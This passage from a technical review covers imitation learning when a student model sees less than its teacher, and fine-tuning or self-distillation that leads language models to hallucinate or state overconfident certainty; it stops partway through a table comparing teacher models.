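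The complete condition is less demanding. It uses the causal diagram with the arrows that lead out of the action removed. If the learner observes a set of variables that blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome, it can match the demonstrator's results by copying the demonstrator's average response to those variables. The brake lights fail this test because they influence both the driver's action and whether that action turns out well. A driver's mood might pass the test. For example, if a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to mood, the learner can choose at random in the same proportions and do just as well.

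If no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that imitation will work, though the numbers in the recordings sometimes still make it possible. A learner that cannot match the demonstrator can still do well. For example, a learner that looks behind the doors can never average 10, but it does get 9.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar test for tasks with several actions in a row. Its example is a learner that trains on silent video and so misses the car horns the driver heard. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska add disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the learner observes. To separate the demonstrator's real responses from coincidences, they use the earlier part of each recording as an instrument, a variable that is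 related to what the demonstrator saw but not to the current disturbance. They also prove an upper bound on the remaining imitation gap.

### Combining imitation with reward

If the learner can score its own attempts, it can discover that looking improves its score. But Weihs and colleagues describe a task where the common plan of copying the teacher first and then improving by reinforcement learning fails. The learner chooses among four doors. The first gives 1 point but opens only with a fixed ten-digit code, in which each digit has three possible values. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 points and the others each lose 2, and only the teacher knows which one gives points. The learner's best policy is to learn the code and take the 1 point. But the teacher always opens the 2-point door, so a learner that copies it ends up guessing among those three doors, for an average of −0.67 points.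 Reinforcement learning would then have to undo that habit and find the correct code among 59,049 possibilities.

Their method, ADVISOR, decides situation by situation whether the student should imitate. Alongside the main policy, it trains an auxiliary one by imitation alone, from what the student sees. If the auxiliary policy matches the teacher in some situation, the student evidently has the information it needs there. The weight on imitation is

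w = exp(−α × KL(teacher ‖ auxiliary)),

and the weight on reinforcement learning is 1 − w. The trainer chooses α. In front of the two doors the divergence is ln 2, so with α = 4 the weight on imitation would be 2⁻⁴, or about 6%. After a look, the right door is obvious and the weight can rise to nearly 1.

Weihs and colleagues compared 15 training methods on 13 tasks. On the four-door task, ADVISOR scored the maximum of 1, while reinforcement learning scored 0, imitation scored −0.59 and ordinary mixtures of the two scored −0.17. Presumably rewards taught the student to choose the first door, and the teacher taught it which code to enter. In another task, the student had to cross a dark grid with rivers of lava and could switch on a light. The teacher knew the way in the dark and never used the switch. ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1, and every other type of method scored 0.

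Some of these tasks were designed to expose the imitation gap, so the results on standard tasks are a fairer test of ADVISOR. When a simulated robot had to reach a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the robot had to find a type of object, reinforcement learning succeeded 32% of the time and ADVISOR 30%, though ADVISOR learned faster. ADVISOR also needs a reward signal, a teacher that can label any situation the student reaches, and a lot of practice.

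### Estimating the cost of looking

Vuorio and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for training from recordings when there is no reward signal. It first infers from the recordings how good or bad each outcome is, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The recordings don't show how much reward the learner would lose by looking, so the trainer has to supply an estimate as a prior distribution. The method then searches in a simulator for the policy with the highest expected reward, given what the learner doesn't yet know about its situation.

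In the two-door example, the estimate can be quite rough, because looking once beats guessing whenever the penalty for looking is below 55 points. Without an estimate, inverse reinforcement learning may treat every situation missing from the recordings as equally bad, and a learner that expects looking to be as bad as the tiger will guess. But when Vuorio and colleagues set the value of listening as high as that of finding the treasure, the learner sometimes kept listening and never opened a door. In a larger maze, a middle range of estimates worked about as well as a reward function written by hand.

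The trainer has to know in advance which actions gather information and are safe to try, and needs a simulator in which the hidden fact varies as it does in reality. The experiments also gave the learner the exact formula for updating its beliefs, which would not be available in a real task. The method suits a trainer who understands the information gap well but cannot write down a reward for the task.

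### Teachers that students can follow

A simpler remedy is to give the demonstrator the learner's view. A demonstrator who doesn't know which door is safe will look first, and the recordings will show the learner that step. A human teaching a robot could work from the robot's camera feed alone. The demonstrations will probably be slower and less impressive, but the robot can use them. But the trainer needs to know what the learner can perceive, which is harder to determine for a neural network that reads images than for a list of sensors.

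When the teacher is also trained by machine learning, its training can encourage it to rely on information the student has too. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses two encoders, one to turn the teacher's observations into vectors and one to do the same for the student's. Training makes the two vectors for the same moment similar and the vectors for different moments distinct, which favors information that both agents have. The teacher then learns the task from its vectors alone. Finally, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the same policy runs on the student's observations.

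They tested this on simulated tasks. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles all around it, while the student sees only the three squares in front and has to turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the teacher knows where five boxes are and the student has to find them using a camera. The table gives the student's average success rate. COSIL trains the student by reinforcement learning with an added term for agreement with the teacher, and SITT penalizes the teacher for actions the student fails to reproduce.

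| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Mammadov and colleagues then repeated the first four methods with students that received the teacher's observations, and all four succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks. The students could therefore learn the tasks with these methods, and their earlier poor results came from a lack of information. In Corners and TunnelVision, the students in the first four rows would have done better with no teacher.

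RAIL's success depends on keeping the teacher's private knowledge out of its vectors. A separate network predicted the goal corner from these vectors at the start of an episode with 25.4% accuracy, about the same as chance. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward influence the teacher's encoder, the teacher still did well, but the student's success rate fell to 28% in Corners and 18% in TunnelVision. They do not prove that private knowledge will always stay out of the vectors. RAIL also needs paired observations from the same moments and a teacher that can be retrained, so it cannot use existing recordings of people. The paper does not compare RAIL with ADVISOR.

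### Learning to search from failed attempts

Although a demonstrator who never looks cannot teach looking, Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* that it can teach a kind of search. Their method, ASTEROID, records what happens when the student tries the task, then trains the student to predict what the demonstrator would do next, given that record.

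Suppose there are three doors with a prize behind one, and the student may try again after a failure. The student opens door A and finds nothing. In training runs with that history, the teacher goes to B half the time and C half the time, so the student learns to try B or C. If B also fails, the teacher always goes to C, and so does the student. The student still copies an average of the teacher's behavior, but each failure rules out some of the situations included in that average.

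In 11 environments, ASTEROID earned about twice the reward of other methods for the same amount of exploration. It needed as little as a hundredth of the practice that reinforcement learning did. Poddar and colleagues also trained a robot arm to pick up a cube with its cameras off. After a failed grasp, the arm tried another spot, and over ten trials it succeeded more often than an arm trained by behavior cloning.

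The student still searches only through actions that the teacher takes in some situation. With the two doors, it would learn to open one at random and switch to the other if it met the tiger. If the doors stayed the same for many rounds, it would still expect to lose 45 in the first round, then gain 10 in every round after that. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest adding explicit safety constraints. ASTEROID is a good choice when a failed attempt wastes a few seconds, as with the cube, but a bad one when a failed attempt destroys a robot.

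### When to copy and when to use reinforcement learning

In many tasks the learner's view is only slightly worse than the teacher's, and the learner doesn't have to seek out information. Song and colleagues modeled this case by assuming that each observation normally reveals the true state but is unreliable with probability δ. They found that the better method depends mainly on how predictable the world is.

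If each action has a fixed result, the learner can combine its observations over time and soon work out the true state. In this case, with unlimited data, a version of DAgger that uses the last L observations falls short of the teacher by at most a constant times δ, plus 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2), where H is the number of steps and S is the number of possible states. If δ is below 1/8, the second term shrinks exponentially as L grows.

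If the state changes at random, old observations go out of date. In the worst case, the mismatch between learner and demonstrator grows in proportion to δH, and a longer memory doesn't reduce it. Reinforcement learning does better because it accounts for the learner's uncertainty. Suppose a glance at the two doors is right 90% of the time. Opening the door it indicates has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the learner should walk away. A policy learned by imitation would open the indicated door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time, for an average score of −9.8.

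Song and colleagues' experiments with simulated walking robots agreed with the theory. When the motors were exact, DAgger with a fully informed teacher matched or beat reinforcement learning and trained faster. As they added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning began to outperform DAgger, although it took longer to train.

They also found that students whose motors had a noise level of 0.2 did better with some teachers trained at higher noise levels than with a teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid robot and modest for a dog. This is probably because a teacher with unsteady motors learns to act similarly in similar situations, so a student that confuses two such situations does less harm. In the first worked example, a driver with a poor view of the edge needed about the same margin as a clumsy one, so a teacher that allows for its own clumsiness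 may also leave enough room for a student that sees badly.

### A vision model that zooms in less

Dai and colleagues found an imitation gap in AI models that answer questions about images. The detail needed to answer is often tiny, such as the lettering on a distant sign. Several recent methods train a student that sees the whole image to match a teacher that sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part. The teacher never has to zoom in, so it doesn't demonstrate zooming to the student. In the training examples, the relevant part took up a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's.

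The original model could call a zoom tool and did so on every question, but four published students trained from it in this way zoomed on only 7% to 59%. Zooming every time may not be ideal, but it raised the original model's accuracy by 9.5 points on two benchmarks, while the students became less accurate when they could choose to zoom. The students also answered "yes" to false statements about images 14 to 28 points more often than the original model, which did so 35% of the time. Language models taught by a copy that has seen the answer can also get worse, by up to 17% in work reviewed in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026).

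Copying did raise the average score across six benchmarks, from 70.5% for the original model to between 76.8% and 80.5% for the four students. A trainer who checked only this average could miss the loss of zooming and the extra false answers.

The gap is unusually easy to close here because the crop comes from the student's own image, so the student can recover it with one zoom. Dai and colleagues' method, LEAP, rewards the student for zooming in on the region the teacher saw and uses the student's wrong answers to train it when to zoom. Their student zoomed on 87% of questions and averaged 82.2% on the benchmarks, but it still agreed with false statements 10 points more often than the original model.

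They also tried rewarding the student for correct final answers instead of for choosing the right region. The student then zoomed in on the relevant detail only 43% of the time, compared with 79% under LEAP, because it could often answer correctly from the full image. Rewarding results may therefore not be enough to teach a learner to look for information if it can often succeed by guessing.

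## Copying a better-informed model's answers and confidence

Language models often train on text from people or larger models that are better informed than they are. This text states correct answers confidently. A model that copies it may learn to answer questions it should decline, and to state guesses with the same confidence.

### Learning to answer without knowing

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) explains that this can happen even if every answer in the training data is correct. Suppose a human demonstrator has better common sense than the model. The human rarely needs to ask about everyday matters, so the model learns to ask just as rarely, even though it needs to ask more often. Like the learner in front of the two doors, it in effect guesses at random and acts as confidently as if it had observed the fact, so the trainer can't tell from its behavior that information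 was missing.

Gao adds that a difference in skill can have the same effect. If using a calculator takes a little effort, a human who is good at mental arithmetic will mostly do without it. A model that copies this human but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator too rarely, even if it sees the same problem. A model that knows more than the human it copies will ask needless questions, which is usually less dangerous.

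John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarized. He discussed fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a huge body of text trains further on a smaller set of examples. One example might ask for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo and give the correct answer, *Solo*. This teaches a model that already has the fact to state facts it has, but it teaches a model without the fact to produce a plausible title anyway. Researchers call plausible but false answers hallucinations. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more often, because ChatGPT has more facts to draw on than they do.

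### Tests with unknown facts

To test this idea, researchers need to find out what a model knows before training it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

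The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Much of that loss was on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, where accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

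The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of answering without a basis.

But Gao and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions the model cannot answer, and a test of facts it used to know is only indirect evidence about such questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the claim more directly with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions chosen so that the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. When tested on new questions, the model favored the right answer if the question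 was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its answers approached half B and half C.

The model had therefore learned a blind guess that suited the unfamiliar training questions as a group, and it used that guess whenever it met another unfamiliar question. The guess can be "I don't know" rather than a false answer. When Kang and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know," the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model gave the reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model's replies therefore depend on which questions have the label as well as how many do.

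Gao expected reinforcement learning to help, because a model that is too confident or too hesitant earns less reward. Kang and colleagues found that this depends on the reward. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a question with four options had an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The model learned to guess when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and learned to decline when declining lost nothing.

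### A small model trained on a larger model's answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction about small models with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Each version answered a set of trivia questions. Wee and Baghdadi kept the right answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know," which gave them one training set that reflected the small model's knowledge and another that reflected the large model's. They trained the small model on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes. The table averages those five tests.

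| Small model's reply | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

Learning from the larger model's answers led the small model to attempt about 1,570 more questions. Its correct and wrong replies each rose by about 787, which more than doubled the number of wrong replies. This made the small model worse for uses where a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, as might be the case in medicine, but better for uses where wrong answers carry no penalty, such as a pub quiz without negative marking.

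The larger model knew more, so the training set based on its knowledge had fewer "I don't know" labels. The student may have learned to decline less often regardless of which facts it lacked. A third training set, based on the small model's knowledge but with as few "I don't know" labels as the larger model's set, would have helped separate the two effects. Wee and Baghdadi also tested only one pair of models.

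### Interference between stored facts

A newer explanation for the loss of known facts is that new facts damage old ones stored in a similar form, which does not involve a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for this explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the earlier finding with newer models. When Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts along with 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. When it trained only on known facts, accuracy did not fall.

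The researchers then invented up to a million places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena," made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee." In both cases the model had to learn answers it had no way of knowing. If fine-tuning does harm mainly by teaching a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do about the same damage. If the harm comes from the model running out of room for facts, a million random identifiers should also do a lot of damage.

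Neither prediction held. After the model learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points, however many places the model learned. Kaplan and colleagues also tried names in between, replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The more a name's internal representation resembled those of real cities before training, the more accuracy fell.

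A simple model of memory shows why. Suppose the network represents each place as a vector k and each possible answer as a vector u, and scores an answer by how well the two match through a matrix of stored associations. One training step on a new place changes the score of answer y for an old place by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector for the new place's country, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures overlap. If Bergadena is in Greece, learning this also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. The random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so learning that it is in Greece does little to Milan's score.

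The experiment is strong evidence that the simplest version of the guessing account doesn't explain why models forget. But it measured only facts the model knew before training, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more likely to invent answers about unfamiliar places, as Gao and Schulman predicted and Kang and colleagues observed. Kang and colleagues' account doesn't predict that a model will get Milan wrong, because Milan is familiar, so both accounts can be right about different errors.

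A habit of guessing might also spread mostly to questions that look similar. Random identifiers would then do little harm under either account. Kaplan and colleagues could test this by asking their trained models about more invented places, with an option to decline, and checking whether models trained on identifiers guess as often as models trained on realistic names.

Other results fit a mixture of causes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that new facts cause errors mainly about the same type of knowledge, but also some about other types. A type with only a few facts, all unknown, did more harm than a type that mixed known and unknown facts, which the number of new facts alone would not explain.

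### The price of fewer false answers

The remedies for false answers have different drawbacks. Stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the data barely reduces accuracy, but the model does not learn the new facts. If the trainer updates only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, the model also fails to learn them. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, a model trained this way kept 93.1% accuracy on old facts but learned only 1% of the new ones.

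If the student needs the new facts, the trainer can penalize it for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This penalty reduced the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The method also worked on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by another model. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from the highest level in any run, compared with 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with attention-only training. Measured from the model's starting point, the drop from ordinary fine-tuning was smaller, at 2.6 points. A judge model preferred the penalized model's answers slightly more often than the ordinary model's (52.3% against 50.5%), but preferred the attention-only model's answers less often (47.2%).

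Teaching the student to decline has a more obvious drawback, which is that it gets fewer questions right. Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers to unknown facts in the half-unknown set to "I don't know." Before the change, the model attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. Afterward, it attempted 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, the change raises the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), training of this kind may also leave models refusing questions they could answer, or still inventing answers to questions they could not.

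### A teacher that has seen the solution

A better-informed teacher can be a copy of the student model. In self-distillation with privileged information, the student copy sees only the problem, while the teacher copy also sees something extra, such as a worked solution. In the on-policy version, the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word) of the student's own answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The trainer needs no larger model, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one mark for the whole answer. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used is also called self-distillation, but it uses an earlier copy of the model that has no extra information.

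The teacher's reasoning changes when it is given the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 math problems that it solved on only some attempts. They varied what other information the model received with each problem and counted how often it used ten words that tend to express doubt, including "wait," "maybe" and "hmm."

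| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model had written after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The total number of doubt words fell by 95%, but much of that is due to the shorter answers. Per 1,000 tokens, doubt words fell by about two thirds, from about 14 to about 5, which is still a large change in how the model reasons.

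Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. On AIME 2024, a hard high-school math competition, the original model scored 54.8%. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score to 51.0%, while training on the aided ones lowered it to 20.2%. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the scores in the same order were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. Every training answer was correct, so a trainer who checked only for errors would have approved both sets.

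The teacher can go straight to the solution because it already knows which approach works. A student that copies this style without that knowledge commits to its first idea and doesn't go back when the idea is wrong. In terms of the driver in the first worked example, the teacher can drive without a margin for error because it already knows where the edge is.

The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so the student may have done worse because it reasoned less, whether or not it expressed doubt. To test the role of doubt, Kim and colleagues trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning but penalized its use of the ten words. Its scores fell, although less than under self-distillation. Its answers also got shorter, so this experiment does not fully separate doubt from length either.

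A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), adds more direct evidence. The researchers cut off failed solutions partway through, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. The phrase gave no hint of what had gone wrong, yet adding it corrected about 15% of the failures. Without it, models that resumed 90% of the way through a failed solution almost never recovered, though they did better from earlier points.

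It is better to doubt too much than too little, just as it is better to leave too much margin in the driving example. A needless check adds only a few words, while a missed error can make the final answer wrong. Most doubts do turn out to be unnecessary. When reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, the step belonged to a faulty line of reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

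### Why self-distillation helps in narrower domains

The on-policy version can do similar damage. When Kim and colleagues trained the same model with SDPO, a leading method of this kind, and showed the teacher the full solution, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, whereas reinforcement learning that scored only the results raised accuracy slightly. The damage was worse when the teacher was updated along with the student. The student's growing confidence then carried over to the teacher, which made the student still more confident.

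Yet SDPO had earlier beaten reinforcement learning in chemistry, tool use and programming, with shorter answers that expressed less doubt. Kim and colleagues think it did well there because the tests closely resembled the training. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions were of the same types. The programming set had 131 problems, used for both training and testing. The math training set, by contrast, had 14,000 varied problems, and the tests used different ones.

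A student model that has practiced a type of problem many times has in effect learned what the teacher knew. It no longer needs to search for a method, so it can reasonably answer as directly as the teacher does. On an unfamiliar problem, it lacks that knowledge but still answers in the same direct style.

Kim and colleagues checked this by training on between 1 and 512 math problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly scored high in training and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. But on competition problems outside the training set, training on the fewest problems hurt performance the most. So self-distillation on a small training set looks good only if the test is equally narrow.

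*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It reexamines SDPO and a related method on code, science, tool use and math, and finds that their gains do not consistently carry over to unseen problems. Most of the gains came from overfitting or from the transfer of reasoning behavior the model already had. The type of model matters too. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found gains especially in models trained to follow instructions, but shows that feedback from an informed teacher can damage how models search for answers when they have a large thinking budget.

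Suppressed doubt is one possible explanation, but researchers have proposed others. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some researchers blame the averaging described in the previous section, since each problem has its own solution and the student sees none of them. Others found that giving the teacher a full solution does more harm than giving it only the final answer. These explanations are compatible, because a fuller solution contains more that the student cannot see.

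The simplest remedy is to show the teacher less. When Kim and colleagues showed it only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning, the student lost less accuracy but still did worse than before training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes more selective methods. One uses a second teacher, which sees the answer but not the problem, to identify and subtract advice that comes only from knowing the answer. This keeps the student's expressions of doubt stable. Another gives the teacher a list of qualities a good answer should have, which leaves room for several approaches. Its gains in accuracy are very small, and it works much better with lists written by people. A third ignores the teacher at any token where it disagrees too strongly with the student.

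### Copying stated confidence

A student can copy a teacher's certainty even more directly if both state their confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 1. A teacher that has seen the solution tends to give a score close to 1, and ordinary on-policy self-distillation trains the student to match that score along with the rest of the answer.

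The analysis has three propositions. Let x be the question and z the teacher's extra information. Let μ(x) be the probability that the answer is right given only x, and μ_T(x, z) the probability given both x and z.

The first proposition is that the student cannot reproduce μ_T(x, z), because it doesn't see z. Under squared error, the student's best prediction is μ(x), its own success rate. The remaining error is the average variance of μ_T given x, which training cannot remove.

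Zhang and colleagues prove that a teacher with information about which answer to write makes more predictable choices, on average, than someone who sees only x. Their formula is H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X), where A is the written reasoning, H is entropy and I is the information that Z provides about A. They conclude that copying makes the student too certain as well, but this doesn't follow in general. In the two-door example, the teacher is completely certain, yet a student that copies the teacher's average behavior chooses each door half the time.

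The third proposition covers what the first leaves out. Suppose a student gets half of a certain type of question right, and the teacher knows which answers are right. The teacher assigns a confidence of 1 to the right answers and 0 to the others, so its average confidence is 0.5, the same as the student's success rate. A student that copies these numbers without knowing which answers are right would state 1 or 0 at random. Its confidence would be useless for any single question, but it would not be too high on average.

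In practice, trainers usually give the teacher extra information that helps, such as a correct solution or a successful earlier attempt. The teacher is then confident nearly every time, so the student learns to state a confidence near 1 while still getting half its answers wrong. Averaging alone would make the student's confidence uninformative, and selecting helpful information also raises it.

### Whether distillation made confidence worse

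Zhang and colleagues' results do not match their claim that self-distillation systematically worsened the models' overconfidence. They tested SDPO and SDFT on two models and two kinds of task. SDFT shows the teacher an expert demonstration. The table gives each model's average stated confidence and, in brackets, how many percentage points it was above the model's accuracy.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
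|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

Stated confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. With SDPO, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31.0% to 80.6%. Someone who trusted its stated confidence would have been misled much less often than before training.

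It is also unclear how much of the remaining overconfidence comes from the informed teacher. The models were already far too confident before self-distillation. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models by reinforcement learning without such a teacher. They measured calibration error, which is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. This error was larger after reinforcement learning than after SDPO in three of the four combinations of model and task.

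Confidence scores can become less useful even when the gap shrinks. A useful score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer on tool use, the original Qwen3-8B gave the right answer a strictly higher score 39.6% of the time. After SDFT, this fell to 8.5% because nearly all its scores were the same, so a user could no longer use them to tell which answers to check. This measure also fell for Olmo-3-7B on science questions after SDFT, but it rose in the other six cases.

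An overconfident teacher can pass on its bias even when it has no privileged information. In one experiment from *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but was right 44.7% of the time. A student trained on its probabilities had a confidence of 48% and was right 26.6% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from about 30 points to 21, but the student's confidence was nearly twice its accuracy.

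### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues base a remedy, CaOPD, on the first proposition. The student attempts each training question several times without help, and a checker marks the answers. If the student gets three out of eight right, the trainer replaces the confidence stated in its answer with 0.375, and does the same in the information the teacher sees. The rest of the training is unchanged, so the student still learns from the teacher how to solve the problem, but it learns how confident to be from its own results.

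This had little effect on accuracy, which changed by −0.4 to +4.7 points compared with ordinary SDFT or SDPO. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in every case. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, it fell from 32.0 points after SDFT to −0.7.

But that average combines errors in both directions. The same model's calibration error was still 22.8 points, down from 32.1, so its confidence in individual answers was often far too high or too low. On science questions, its confidence fell to 11.8 points below its accuracy. Olmo-3-7B's confidence still exceeded its accuracy in all four of its tests, by 8.1 to 22.7 points. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, CaOPD cut the calibration error from 59.9 points to 35.8, which is still too large to rely on the model's confidence.

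The method also needs a reliable way to mark answers, which exists for chemistry questions but not for most advice. About eight attempts per question were enough. SDPO already makes several attempts, so it needs little extra computation, but SDFT has to make them in addition to its usual training.

Reinforcement learning can penalize miscalibration instead, but this lowers accuracy more. On science questions, Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning without the penalty had an accuracy of 74.5% and a calibration error of 16.9 points. Two methods that include the penalty reduced the calibration error to 14.3 and 15.1 points, but accuracy fell to 65.8% and 61.6%. CaOPD combined with SDPO achieved 80.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 14.1 points.

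A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can also provide better confidence labels. In the experiment with the overconfident teacher, a probe was 52% confident on average and right 50.3% of the time. A student trained on the probe's probabilities was 35.5% confident and right 29.4% of the time. It was better calibrated and slightly more accurate than the student trained on the teacher's own probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) likewise finds that a student's stated confidence follows whichever labels it trained on. Training on the model's own stated confidence left the student about as far from the probe's estimates as no training at all.

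A probe that is accurate for the teacher can be wrong for the student. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a reliability estimate fitted to a teacher will be too optimistic in situations that the teacher could handle but a weaker student could not. In tasks with many steps, compounding errors can make the estimate even less reliable. Researchers have largely not tested whether calibration carries over to smaller agents, so for now a trainer has to measure the student's success rate on the student's own attempts.

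## Choosing a teacher model for reasoning and agent tasks

Trainers can often choose among several teachers, and the choice affects the student's success rate. A strong teacher may skip steps that a small model needs, or rely on calculations that a small model often gets wrong. The capacity-gap claim is that distillation works less well when the teacher is much more capable than the student, so a weaker teacher can produce a better student.

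*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes a test of this claim. If the claim is right, the smallest students should learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one, and this advantage should shrink or reverse as the students grow. If the advantage stays the same, the weaker teacher may simply write better explanations for students of all sizes.

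### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write out their reasoning on 5,000 math problems in solutions called traces. They fine-tuned five students on each teacher's traces, repeated the process three times with fresh traces, and averaged the students' accuracy over four sets of math problems. The table shows seven of the teachers. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the last five columns give the students' scores.

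| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
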